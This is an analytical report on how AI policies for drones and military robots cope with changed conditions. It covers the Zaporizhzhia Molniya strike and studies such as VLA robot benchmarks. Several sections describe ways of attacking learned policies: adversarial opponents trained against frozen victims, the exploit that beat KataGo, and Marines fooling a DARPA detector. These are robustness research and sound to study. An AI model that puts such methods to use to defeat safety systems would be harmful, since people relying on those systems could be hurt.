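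Russian forces then retreated from northern Ukraine, and in most areas their vehicles stopped moving freely along roads. CSIS reports that the roadside footage and the models trained on it became less useful. The team switched to drone footage, which showed the same equipment from new angles and at different sizes and resolutions. The task was still to recognise Russian equipment, but the surroundings and the sensor had changed. CSIS gives no accuracy figures from before and after the switch, so the case shows that the change in conditions mattered but not how much performance fell.

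Conditions also differ along the front. Bondar told Breaking Defense that developers often tailored their datasets to one sector and one type of drone. In early 2025 both sides were dug in around Bakhmut, while elsewhere small groups of Russian soldiers were crossing open ground. A model trained on data from one sector might therefore have had few examples of what was common in another. Altitude matters too, because a high-flying reconnaissance drone films a vehicle from a different angle and a greater distance than a low-flying attack drone does. The type of camera also affects whether footage is suitable for training.

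In the terms used for the patrol vehicle, moving to another sector changes the environment, and changing the camera or the aircraft changes the platform. Ukrainian developers narrowed the training distribution to fit each use. The Avengers team found that several small models, each trained for a particular source such as one type of drone, were much more accurate than a single comprehensive model. A small model also runs on a cheap onboard computer and takes less time to retrain. But the developers need a new model, or at least new data, whenever the use changes.

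Models may be unable to learn some distinctions, however often developers retrain them. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's footage came from cheap analogue cameras. Models trained on it could tell a tank from a person, but nobody had found a way to make them tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. If the cause is the kind of sensor limit that Majumdar and colleagues formalised, more images from the same cameras will not help.

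### Collecting footage and retraining

By 2025 Ukraine had a routine for responding to these changes. Drones and other sources supplied footage, and volunteers, companies and officials labelled it to a common standard that recorded details such as season and resolution. A company could then select footage from the government's dataset that was shot with a camera and from a height similar to its own product's. It trained its model on government computers, and only the finished, encrypted model left them. The Avengers team kept a set of test images that did not overlap with the training data. The set included vehicles in different colours and vehicles partly hidden by bushes or nets.

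Developers then repeated the process as conditions changed. Both armies caused some of the changes deliberately, by using decoys and camouflage, and others came from the seasons, new equipment or a moving front. CSIS describes one case outside drone control, a Ukrainian network of microphones called Zvook that identifies aircraft and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appeared, the team needed about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updated all the stations remotely.

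Russian developers have tried to shorten the same cycle. The manufacturer Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E, which automates checking new data, retraining the model and returning it to the aircraft. One version is for units in the field. Bondar treats the system as evidence of the company's competence in computer vision, but the product description does not show that any unit uses it. By August 2025, observers were predicting Kronshtadt's bankruptcy.

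The Ukrainian models depend on engineers who change them between flights using footage labelled by other people, whereas SPARC, the racing policy, adapted to unfamiliar cars without retraining. A good success rate over several months therefore reflects the model, its engineers and their supply of data together, and is weak evidence that the original model would have kept working without that support.

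The model is also out of date for part of each update cycle. If conditions at the front changed every four weeks and each update took one week, drones would fly with an outdated model a quarter of the time. During that week, their performance would depend on how well the old model generalised to the new conditions.

Retraining by developers suggests that models lose value when conditions change, but it doesn't show how quickly. Developers may be responding to a small decline, a complete failure or a request to recognise new equipment. A simple test would be to freeze a copy of a model and score it every month on new footage. The drop in its score would show how much performance is lost without retraining. Ukraine probably has the data to do this, but the 2025 accounts contain no such figures.

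An army that is not at war has no recent combat footage. CSIS advises such countries to start building datasets well in advance, but they would still have to guess which front, season and enemy equipment to include. Since each retrained model is a new policy, an army would also have to decide whether results and legal approval for the previous version still applied.

### From the sceptical assessment of 2025 to late 2026

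In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War called promises of an immediate revolution in AI drones "premature". It cited the technical faults already described and noted that both sides had turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable. These drones were simple and resistant to jamming, and an army could build them in quantity without waiting for machine vision to mature. The institute also relayed reports of 30 to 50 test launches a day of the self-targeting Russian drones mentioned earlier.

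The assessment soon needed revising for last-mile guidance. Bondar found that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya came with basic homing, and cites reports of about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025 alone. That is large-scale deployment, although launch counts do not measure how often homing guided the drone or how often it hit. On the Ukrainian side, CSIS had identified only 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million ordered in 2024, or about 0.5 per cent, but Bondar warned that the true total might be much higher. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's drone, according to NPR.

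Drones that select their own targets have also advanced, but the evidence is less direct. In April 2026 Bondar concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Investigators had found communications modems in V2Us recovered in June and July 2025, but not in those recovered in October and November. The missing modems, the onboard computer and the drone's observed behaviour suggest that no operator was choosing the final target, but they do not show how often the drone chose correctly.

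CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in mid-2026, seems to contradict itself on whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous systems. It states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. In the more demanding version the paper describes, a machine receives a goal, plans its own route, finds and identifies a target, and chooses how to strike it. A drone that flies to a preprogrammed location and selects an object there does much less, but it would still count as an autonomous weapon system under the Red Cross definition.

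| Function | Use by late 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to a target that a person has selected | Regular use by both sides | Production and launch figures, manufacturers' accounts |
| Selecting a target near a programmed destination | Russian attacks and tests, Ukrainian tests | Wreckage, officials' statements |
| Planning and carrying out a whole attack from a general goal | None, according to CSIS | CSIS's assessment |

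Developers distinguish demonstrations from mass use. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but that "massive deployment" was a different challenge and still far off. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Sine Engineering, said his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving without making a product that people could be sure of.

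A drone can pass a test despite a problem that could make it fail in combat. In a test that the newspaper watched in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheaper attack drone, which had to find the same car. Light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. It eventually corrected itself without help from the operators and reached the car. In combat, the target might have moved or the battery might have run out by then.

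Large-scale use reveals faults that a demonstration can miss. A fault that affects one flight in 50 has a 98 per cent chance of not appearing in a single demonstration, but it will cause about 200 failures in 10,000 flights. Large-scale use also exposes systems to conditions that a demonstrator can avoid, such as dirty lenses, hurried soldiers and crowded streets.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

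On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the findings of Ukrainian officials and investigators, which The New York Times published on 24 August. According to these findings, operators sent the drone towards the station, and software selected the exact target in the last part of the flight. The developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching its target.

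Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but "casualties" can include the injured.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the evidence that no pilot was in control. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators also found small commercial computers in the wreckage of Molniya drones that had struck the city. Ukrainian officials said they could read the stored terrain images that helped the drones stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack.

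This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but weaker evidence that its software selected a target. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) acknowledges that a drone without an antenna could be flying to stored coordinates, but argues that such a drone would not need so powerful a computer. Navigating by terrain images also requires a computer, however, so the computer's presence does not establish that the software selected a target. The code is more informative, but it shows only what the software could do, and the drone may have crashed before using that function. DroneXL therefore overstates the evidence when it calls the code "proof of what the hardware was doing". Outsiders also depend on the officials' account of this drone, because the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two others.

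Nobody has established whether target recognition failed. The software may have identified a propane tank correctly and then steered into a building that it had not detected or could not avoid. It may instead have mistaken something else for a tank, or recognised nothing and followed its programmed course into the wall. The published accounts contain no reference to camera footage or software logs from the last seconds.

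The deaths do not settle the question either, because civilians could also have died if the drone had worked as the investigators think its developers intended. It would then have exploded at the propane tanks of a petrol station. People chose the station as the destination and propane tanks as a category to attack, so better recognition would have made the drone more likely to hit what they had chosen.

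Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the weapon as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in simulation to hunt specific objects. If he is right, the crash could be an example of the sim-to-real gap, with a building standing where the simulator had open space. But the accounts don't include the training data or simulator needed to check this.

One crash is also little evidence of how often the system fails. The city's acting mayor counted 54 Russian drone hits on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July, but the count does not separate autonomous drones from piloted ones. Wreckage is a biased sample, because a drone that fails to detonate leaves more to examine than one that works. Petrol pumps and propane tanks stay in one place, so even a high success rate against them would be poor evidence of how the system performs against targets that move or hide.

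Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine was also testing self-targeting systems in Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, and Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so that they can fix them. If so, they are using flights over an inhabited city to retrain the system, and the version that crashed in July may no longer be in use.

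## Why an opponent makes generalisation harder

Snow and worn motors can cause a policy to fail by accident, but an enemy who studies a system's mistakes can deliberately create the conditions in which it fails. Both armies in Ukraine already do a simple version of this with decoys and camouflage. Most of the tests described so far measure average performance, which is a poor guide to how a policy will perform against such an enemy.

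### Natural and chosen shift

Natural distribution shift, from causes such as weather, season and wear, can be large, but its direction doesn't depend on where the policy is weak. An opponent gains when the policy fails, and so looks for its weak points and chooses shifts that exploit them.

Suppose the patrol vehicle also has to report intruders, and misses them in 1 per cent of the situations that arise by chance. If an intruder can bring about one of those situations with probability q, and otherwise faces ordinary conditions, the probability of a miss is

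q + (1 − q) × 0.01

If an autonomous vehicle ordinarily misses 1 per cent of intruders, an intruder who can create a situation in which it always fails, and who manages this half the time, gets past it in 50.5 per cent of attempts. Retraining might cut the ordinary miss rate to 0.1 per cent, but if the vehicle still fails in the situation the intruder creates, the intruder's success rate only falls to 50.05 per cent.

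If q is 1, the intruder has moved all the probability onto situations that made up 1 per cent of the old distribution. Total variation is then 0.99, and the limit on expected cost is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. In the earlier example, snow displaced good and bad sites alike, so the vehicle's expected cost stayed below the limit, but an opponent can raise the cost to the limit.

If a policy misses an intruder in 1 per cent of situations, someone who tried situations at random would need 100 attempts on average to find a miss, and 300 attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Guards would probably catch a real intruder long before that. But an opponent with a copy of the policy and a good simulator needs only computing time to search, and a weak point found this way may work against every vehicle that runs the same policy.

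### Opponents trained to cause failure

An adversarial policy is trained to make another particular policy, the victim, fail. It can affect the victim's sensor readings only by acting in their shared surroundings, as a pedestrian or an enemy soldier would. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Adversarial Policies* on simulated robots that competed in pairs. The victims had learned by self-play, practising against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The team then froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps.

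Freezing the victim makes the attacker's problem much easier. Let T(s, a, v) be the distribution of next states when the attacker takes action a and the victim takes action v in state s. If the victim's policy π_v never changes, the attacker faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π_v(v | s)

Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a policy and then freeze it. This keeps the test results valid, but it also lets an attacker treat the policy as a fixed part of the environment and train against it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

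In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47 per cent of games, while an adversarial blocker won 86 per cent without ever standing up. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games but lost to the ordinary blocker in 78 per cent. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it.

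Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also outside the runner's training distribution, but they won less than 1 per cent of games, so the runner could cope with unfamiliar behaviour that had not been optimised against it. Not every victim could do so. Random and limp goalkeepers won 30 to 50 per cent of simulated penalty shoot-outs.

In a wrestling game where the attacker lost if it fell over, the attacker did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims. Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But a new attacker trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the original had, using a different tactic.

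### Superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots were not exceptional players, so greater skill might have removed their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, and plays better when it searches more. The researchers could run the network as often as they liked but could not read its internal numbers.

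Their first attacker exploited a quirk in how games end. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo protected by a hand-written rule. The team then trained a second attacker with about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting that plays well above the level of the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

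This attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, because KataGo misjudges the safety of large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before KataGo lost the stones. A safeguard that handed over control when this estimate fell would have acted too late. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a determined opponent will find no flaws to exploit.

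Access to the victim greatly helped the attacker. Without further training, it won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions that showed the weakness. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but training it further brought its win rate back to 47 per cent against a version from May 2023. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two more defences. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and retrained the program for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's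 type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table gives the attackers' win rates.

| Defence | Old attackers | New attacker, main result | New attacker, 65,536 positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the weakness | 0% | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Low single figures | 90% | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | 78% |

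Every defended program did well against existing attackers but badly against a new one trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks exploited variations of the same weakness, which people can easily teach a novice to avoid. The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, an attacker that started afresh won 81 per cent of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096.

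*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network mixing the two designs cut the attack's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent. The test used 24 games from the old attacker, so it doesn't show how the network would do against a new one. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

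Go should be an easy game to defend, since its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board and each turn offers a limited set of moves. But the researchers had unlimited practice against an exact copy of the system they attacked. An enemy might get a copy from captured machines, but would also need a realistic simulator to practise in.

### A walking robot and eight marines

Physical machines have similar weak points. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024), Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, including one used in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, a contest in real underground sites. They trained an attacker to choose sequences of small disturbances, within limits based on field experience. These sequences destabilised the controller even on flat ground, and the team confirmed the method on the real robot.

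In a simpler simulated example, the researchers let the attacker push the robot from one side only, retrained the controller, and then allowed pushes from both sides. The next attacker pushed mostly from the side that the retraining had left out. Some of the disturbances were errors in the robot's own estimate of its orientation, which an enemy could not easily control. The study is therefore better evidence that hidden weak points exist than that an enemy could exploit them.

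In the best-known military example, Marines found a detection system's weak points themselves. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) recounts a test from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a robotic system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to touch the robot without being noticed, and it detected none of them. Some moved in ways that did not resemble walking, and others hid behind ordinary objects.

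The original source is Phil Root, a DARPA official who described the test to Scharre. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* relies on an excerpt from the same book, so it is not independent confirmation. Task & Purpose gives no date for the test, no detection rate for people walking normally and no technical report that outsiders could check. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a detector that catches nearly a third of such approaches. Some of the marines went in pairs, so the attempts were not all independent and the evidence is weaker still.

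Scharre told the magazine that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. The marines also knew what the training data contained because they had supplied it. If Root's account is accurate, though, they defeated the detector in only a day and without technical skill.

### Training against many opponents

Developers can respond by training a policy against opponents. In plain self-play, where each side practises against the other's latest version, a policy tends to overfit to that version and forget how to beat earlier ones, as Gavin and Bronz (2026) explain in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is to keep old opponents in a pool and practise more often against the difficult ones.

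In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues compared methods of training small drones to chase and evade each other. They scored each method by the lower of its pursuer's and evader's win rates against drones trained by the other methods. Training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27, practising equally against a pool of opponents scored 0.40, and practising more against the difficult opponents in a pool scored 0.59. When the drones started from a wider range of positions, the best score fell to 0.44. In real flights, the best method's pursuer captured the evader in 27 of 31 attempts, but only two in five against evaders from the equal-practice method.

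The best method was unexpectedly worse than the equal-practice pool at catching a hovering drone. Hovering shared a difficulty score with two kinds of moving target, so success against those reduced practice against hovering. Giving hovering its own score fixed the problem, which the researchers had found through testing. An army might discover such a weakness only when an enemy exploited it.

Training against a pool of opponents is not always better than self-play. In *AgilePE*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained pursuers to keep an evading drone in view. With equal practice, plain self-play did best on average as both pursuer and evader, but a pool that favoured difficult opponents produced the best pursuers against pool-trained evaders. These rankings rest on two training runs per method. Self-play also showed signs of forgetting. Against one fixed evader, its pursuers kept the target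 in view about 72 per cent of the time a third of the way through training, but about 48 per cent at the end.

Research on drone racing gives some support for training against opponents. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) found that policies trained in competition transferred more reliably to real drones than policies trained alone to follow the course, and showed "some degree of generalization" to new opponents. In military research, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated fighters that, in the last stage of training, face opponents drawn at random from policies trained earlier in the project. This adds variety, but unlike a real enemy pilot, every opponent comes from the same simulator and a small set of reward functions.

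A policy trained against an opponent encounters only the tactics that opponent finds. *Keep on Going* (2025), on humanoid robots, warns that the attacker may stop improving during training, in which case the policy overfits to a weak opponent. Tests against a single attacker can also mislead. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) set 432 attackers against each of six defences and found little overlap between defences in the strongest 5 per cent of attackers. An army that compared two products using one attacker could therefore choose the weaker product. Faster search would allow larger and more varied tests, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that needs no trained attacker to find situations in which a policy fails. An enemy with a copy of the policy could use the same method.

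### More sensors and faster updates

A second sensor helps if whatever deceives one does not deceive the other. Suppose a prepared intruder gets past the patrol vehicle's camera half the time and past a heat sensor half the time. If the misses are independent and either sensor can raise the alarm, the intruder succeeds in a quarter of attempts. If the same disguise works on both, the second sensor adds nothing. Letting either sensor raise the alarm also increases false alarms, since two sensors that each give them in 5 per cent of quiet periods would together give them in almost 10 per cent. Requiring both sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but the intruder would then succeed three times in four.

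More information can make a policy easier to attack. The runner in the simulated game did better against the adversarial opponent when it could not see that opponent. Gleave and colleagues also found their attack much less effective on simulated four-legged wrestlers, which received 15 numbers about the opponent's position, than on human-shaped ones, which received 24. These results are a reason for caution, but the two kinds of robot differ in other ways, and neither experiment tested the proposal to combine different types of sensor.

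The Go experiments offer better evidence on fast updates. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as retraining the program to beat them. A defender who has seen an attack can therefore counter it with relatively little computing, which limits how long an enemy can reuse it. However, *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, points out that defences tend to counter specific attacks, while an attacker needs only one undefended route.

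The defender also has to notice an attack before it can train against it. Every lost Go game leaves a complete record to train on, but an intruder who gets past a detector may leave no record. Retraining on recent battlefield footage has the same problem if the footage comes mainly from targets that the system or its operators recognised. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2021) concludes that conflict will expose autonomous systems to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

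### Deceiving soldiers and deceiving machines

Enemies deceive soldiers too. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to mislead German commanders about where the invasion of France would land. A detector with known weak points may still be better than a tired sentry, so those weak points alone are not enough reason to reject it.

However, people and machines fail in different ways. The ICRC argued in 2019 that image-recognition software makes mistakes a human never would, because it does not understand meaning or context. This difference has been measured in Go, where KataGo easily beats amateurs but loses to the adversary, which amateurs beat. The amateurs resist this one trick better than KataGo does, although they are far weaker at ordinary play.

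If 100 vehicles run the same policy, a trick that reliably defeats one will probably defeat nearly all of them until an update arrives. By comparison, if a trick deceives three sentries in ten, an enemy who tries it at 100 posts will get past about 30 of them, though shared training or a false order can mislead a whole unit of soldiers. A successful update can also protect every vehicle at once, whereas new instructions may not reach every sentry.

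To compare a detector fairly with human sentries, testers would have marines approach both along the same routes, sometimes walking normally and sometimes trying to deceive them, and count the misses and false alarms of each. The published account of the Squad X test mentions no sentries. Root recalled that two of the marines were giggling the whole way, so sentries might well have done better than the detector.

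## One policy for many tasks and machines

Many of the failures described so far involved narrowly trained policies. The Squad X detector was trained on six days of marines walking about, and each specialised quadcopter policy was trained on variations of one drone. Some developers expect such failures to become much rarer once they train a single large policy on many places, jobs and machines. If they are right, the limits on generalisation are temporary, and an army could eventually treat a new base or vehicle as routine.

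### The argument from language models

Older language programs usually did one job, such as translation. Developers then trained single models on very large and varied collections of text, and these models could combine what they had learned to solve new problems. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) at Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, call this compositional generalisation and argue that robots can acquire it in a similar way.

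The theory described earlier gives this argument some support. As the PAC-Bayes example showed, adding more training sites of the same kind cannot remove the penalty for a distribution shift. Adding new kinds of site can reduce the shift, however, because a snowy base is no longer outside the training distribution once training includes snow.

The argument holds in military use only if four things are true. Variety in training must improve performance in unfamiliar conditions more than extra data alone would. Different places, tasks and machines must have enough in common for experience of one to help with another. Developers must be able to obtain varied data for the job. Wartime conditions must fall within or close to the range covered in training.

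Developers of language models had plenty of training data because people had already written the text, but robot developers have to record movements themselves or generate them in simulation.

### TIAMAT and the case for rough simulations

DARPA's TIAMAT programme (Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies) tries to get variety from simulators. Developers usually build a simulator that resembles reality as closely as possible, but training in it can take months or years, according to DARPA's *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023). Alvaro Velasquez, the programme's manager at its launch, argued that a policy trained this way overfits to the simulator's version of physics. TIAMAT's hypothesis is that many rough simulators, supplemented by a few accurate ones, will produce policies that transfer better and faster.

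This could work because rough simulators are wrong in different ways. A policy that exploits an error in one will do badly in the others, so training favours behaviour that works in all of them. Domain randomisation uses the same idea, but usually varies the settings of a single simulator. Noorani and colleagues argue that such methods assume a small sim-to-real gap, which even the best simulators do not achieve. They cite a 2023 study of robot navigation by Joanne Truong and others in which lower-fidelity simulation led to better transfer.

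The simulators also need to share elements that mean the same thing in each, which Noorani and colleagues call semantic anchors. Doors, for example, differ in appearance but all provide access. Traffic laws and logical formulas can also serve as anchors, and DARPA's web page *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies* adds rules of engagement. Such structures are tiny compared with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, so a policy that uses them might need little new data when its surroundings change.

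The research institute SRI leads one of the teams. Its *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems* describes a planned system called FLASH, which would learn what objects are for instead of what they look like. It would treat a chair as something to sit on, so a stack of rocks could count as one. Susmit Jha, who leads the work, gives a bombed building as a military example, because doors and streets there no longer resemble those in training. Learning by function could improve perception and planning in such places. It would help less with control, since a robot that recognises a fallen door as a possible bridge still has to find out whether the door will bear its weight.

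Other teams are testing different ideas. The University of Central Florida is applying the distributionally robust optimisation described earlier. Duke University wants to separate the parts of a policy that depend on the robot's body from those that depend on the task, so developers could replace one and keep the other. A Maryland-led team has a $2.8 million grant for work on symbolic reasoning, according to UMIACS, the University of Maryland's institute for computer research.

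### Same-day transfer and the two competitions

TIAMAT aims to transfer a policy within a day, partly because the US Air Force plans its operations in a 24-hour cycle. The policy is allowed to adapt during that day, so it doesn't have to work immediately in a new place. The programme has two competitions.

| | Abstract Planning and Semantic Understanding | Indy Autonomous Challenge |
|---|---|---|
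| Machine | Four-legged robot | Full-size driverless racing car |
| What varies | Scenery, terrain and instructions | Physical conditions such as tyre grip, at high speed |
| Simulation phase | An hour to explore unseen indoor and outdoor places, then a new instruction | Training and tests in rough and accurate simulators |
| Real-world phase | Eight hours of practice at an undisclosed site | Tests of the successful policies on a track |

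Noorani and colleagues say that teams should not simply switch between ready-made solutions during the adaptation period, so the contests should measure how flexible a single system is. The robot contest changes both the environment and the task, while the racing contest mainly changes the environment. Neither contest, as described, requires a team to move a policy from one kind of machine to another, although DARPA wants autonomy that works on "a variety of platforms".

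Eight hours of practice is realistic at a base that an army already occupies. An army could rarely practise on ground held by an enemy, so a good score would be weak evidence of performance there unless the army could practise on similar terrain elsewhere.

One proposed scoring measure gives a robot credit for returning an object close in meaning to the one requested, such as a mug instead of a wineglass. This is reasonable for household objects, but an ambulance is also close in meaning to an army lorry, and a military user would need to count confusing the two as a complete failure.

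Each phase lasts 18 months. The Indy Autonomous Challenge (2024) announced its three-year contract in October 2024. If both phases followed that schedule, the first ended around April 2026 and the second will end around October 2027. DARPA's programme page gives neither the results of the first competition nor the progress of the second phase. DARPA originally planned to cut the field from six teams to three after the first competition, but Noorani and colleagues counted 14 participants in 2025 (they name only 13 lead institutions). TIAMAT has a clear hypothesis and a suitable way to test it, but it provides no evidence for or against that hypothesis until DARPA publishes scores.

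### Models that turn images and instructions into movement

The best evidence so far comes from civilian robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers start with a model that has already learned to relate images to text, then train it on recordings of robots with an instruction attached to each. Training adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to maximise

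E[ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

where a_{t:t+H} is the recorded sequence of actions over the next H steps, o_{t−T:t} is what the robot has recently observed, and C_t is the context, which includes the instruction. This is imitation learning with an extra input. It removes one obstacle that the patrol vehicle faced, because a user could now replace "inspect the fence" with "escort the fuel truck". The policy might still not know how to escort a truck.

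Physical Intelligence's model π0.7, released in April 2026, has about five billion parameters. On most of the company's robots, it generates one second of movement at a time, and the robot carries out a third or half of that before the model generates more. Its input can include the next step in words, generated pictures of how the scene should look after that step, and labels for the speed and quality of the recorded attempt. The labels let the developers train the model on clumsy and failed attempts too, then ask for the highest quality when the model is in use.

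Ai and colleagues warn that a model trained on varied recordings without these labels averages together different ways of doing a job, and does the job worse. In their experiments, varied data improved performance when the context was detailed. Somebody therefore has to describe what happened in the recordings, as well as collect them from many machines and operators.

In an earlier experiment, Physical Intelligence tested the value of varied training data more directly by retraining its previous model, π0.5, several times and leaving out a different source of data each time. With all the data, the robot followed instructions 86 per cent of the time in tests with familiar kinds of object. This fell to 74 per cent without recordings from other types of robot, and to 66 per cent without recordings from other homes. Leaving out material from the web made no difference in these tests.

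Recordings of other machines and places thus improved the performance of a robot that appeared in neither set, which supports the claim that they have something useful in common. However, removing a source also makes the training set smaller, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

### New objects and new places

*LaST1.0* (November 2026), which describes a model for controlling a two-armed robot, shows how quickly results are improving. The robot put an object in a bag 70 per cent of the time under training conditions, and just as often when other objects were scattered around the workspace. Its success rate fell to 55 per cent when a banana replaced the bottle of facial cleanser used in training, and to 50 per cent when the object lay outside the area covered in training. The model averaged 58 per cent across the three changes, compared with 42 per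 cent for its predecessor and 22 per cent for a rival called Cosmos Policy.

*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports that the VLAct model completed 92.5 per cent of short tasks under familiar conditions. It scored 82.5 per cent on longer tasks outside its training conditions, nearly twice the score of a similar model without the extra pre-training. VLAct's two scores come from different tasks and scoring rules, so the ten-point difference between them is not a generalisation gap in the sense used earlier. The researchers also made only ten attempts at each task.

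Results are lower in some tests of models that have seen only a few demonstrations of the task. In *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost benchmark for real robots, the best model, π0.5, averaged 0.53 on familiar tasks. MolmoAct2 scored higher on average outside its training conditions than inside them. This may be because the two averages cover different tasks, since two of the familiar tasks had no altered version.

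In one test in that benchmark, robots that had learned to shake a pepper pot one, two or three times had to shake it four or five times. No model averaged more than 0.27 on any of the altered counting tasks, which suggests that the models had learned something narrower than a person would. The same weakness could matter on a patrol that requires a machine to check a gate four times before moving on.

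Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. It did much better than the company's earlier models. But training had included many other homes, so a test in a different kind of place would be more useful to a military buyer. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, an April 2026 study of long household tasks, also warned that VLAs "remain sensitive to distribution shifts".

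### New tasks described in words

Performance on new tasks is less even. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts at unfamiliar tasks. In the recorded examples, it closed a microwave but failed to close a laptop. Its results also varied on tasks from its training data, where it always succeeded at taking meat off a grill but never at placing cups. A buyer who knew only the list of training tasks would have had trouble predicting these results.

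The newer π0.7 can learn some tasks through coaching, in which a person gives one instruction at a time. The developers can then train a second policy to give those instructions in the person's place. Ai and colleagues used this method to get a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes such results as "the first signs of compositional generalization".

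An early air-fryer experiment succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 95 per cent after the researchers spent about half an hour improving the wording of the task, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup, says its new robot brain*. Simple tests may therefore underestimate what a large policy can do. But a soldier who worded an order badly could get a robot that nearly always fails, and might not have the time or equipment to find out why.

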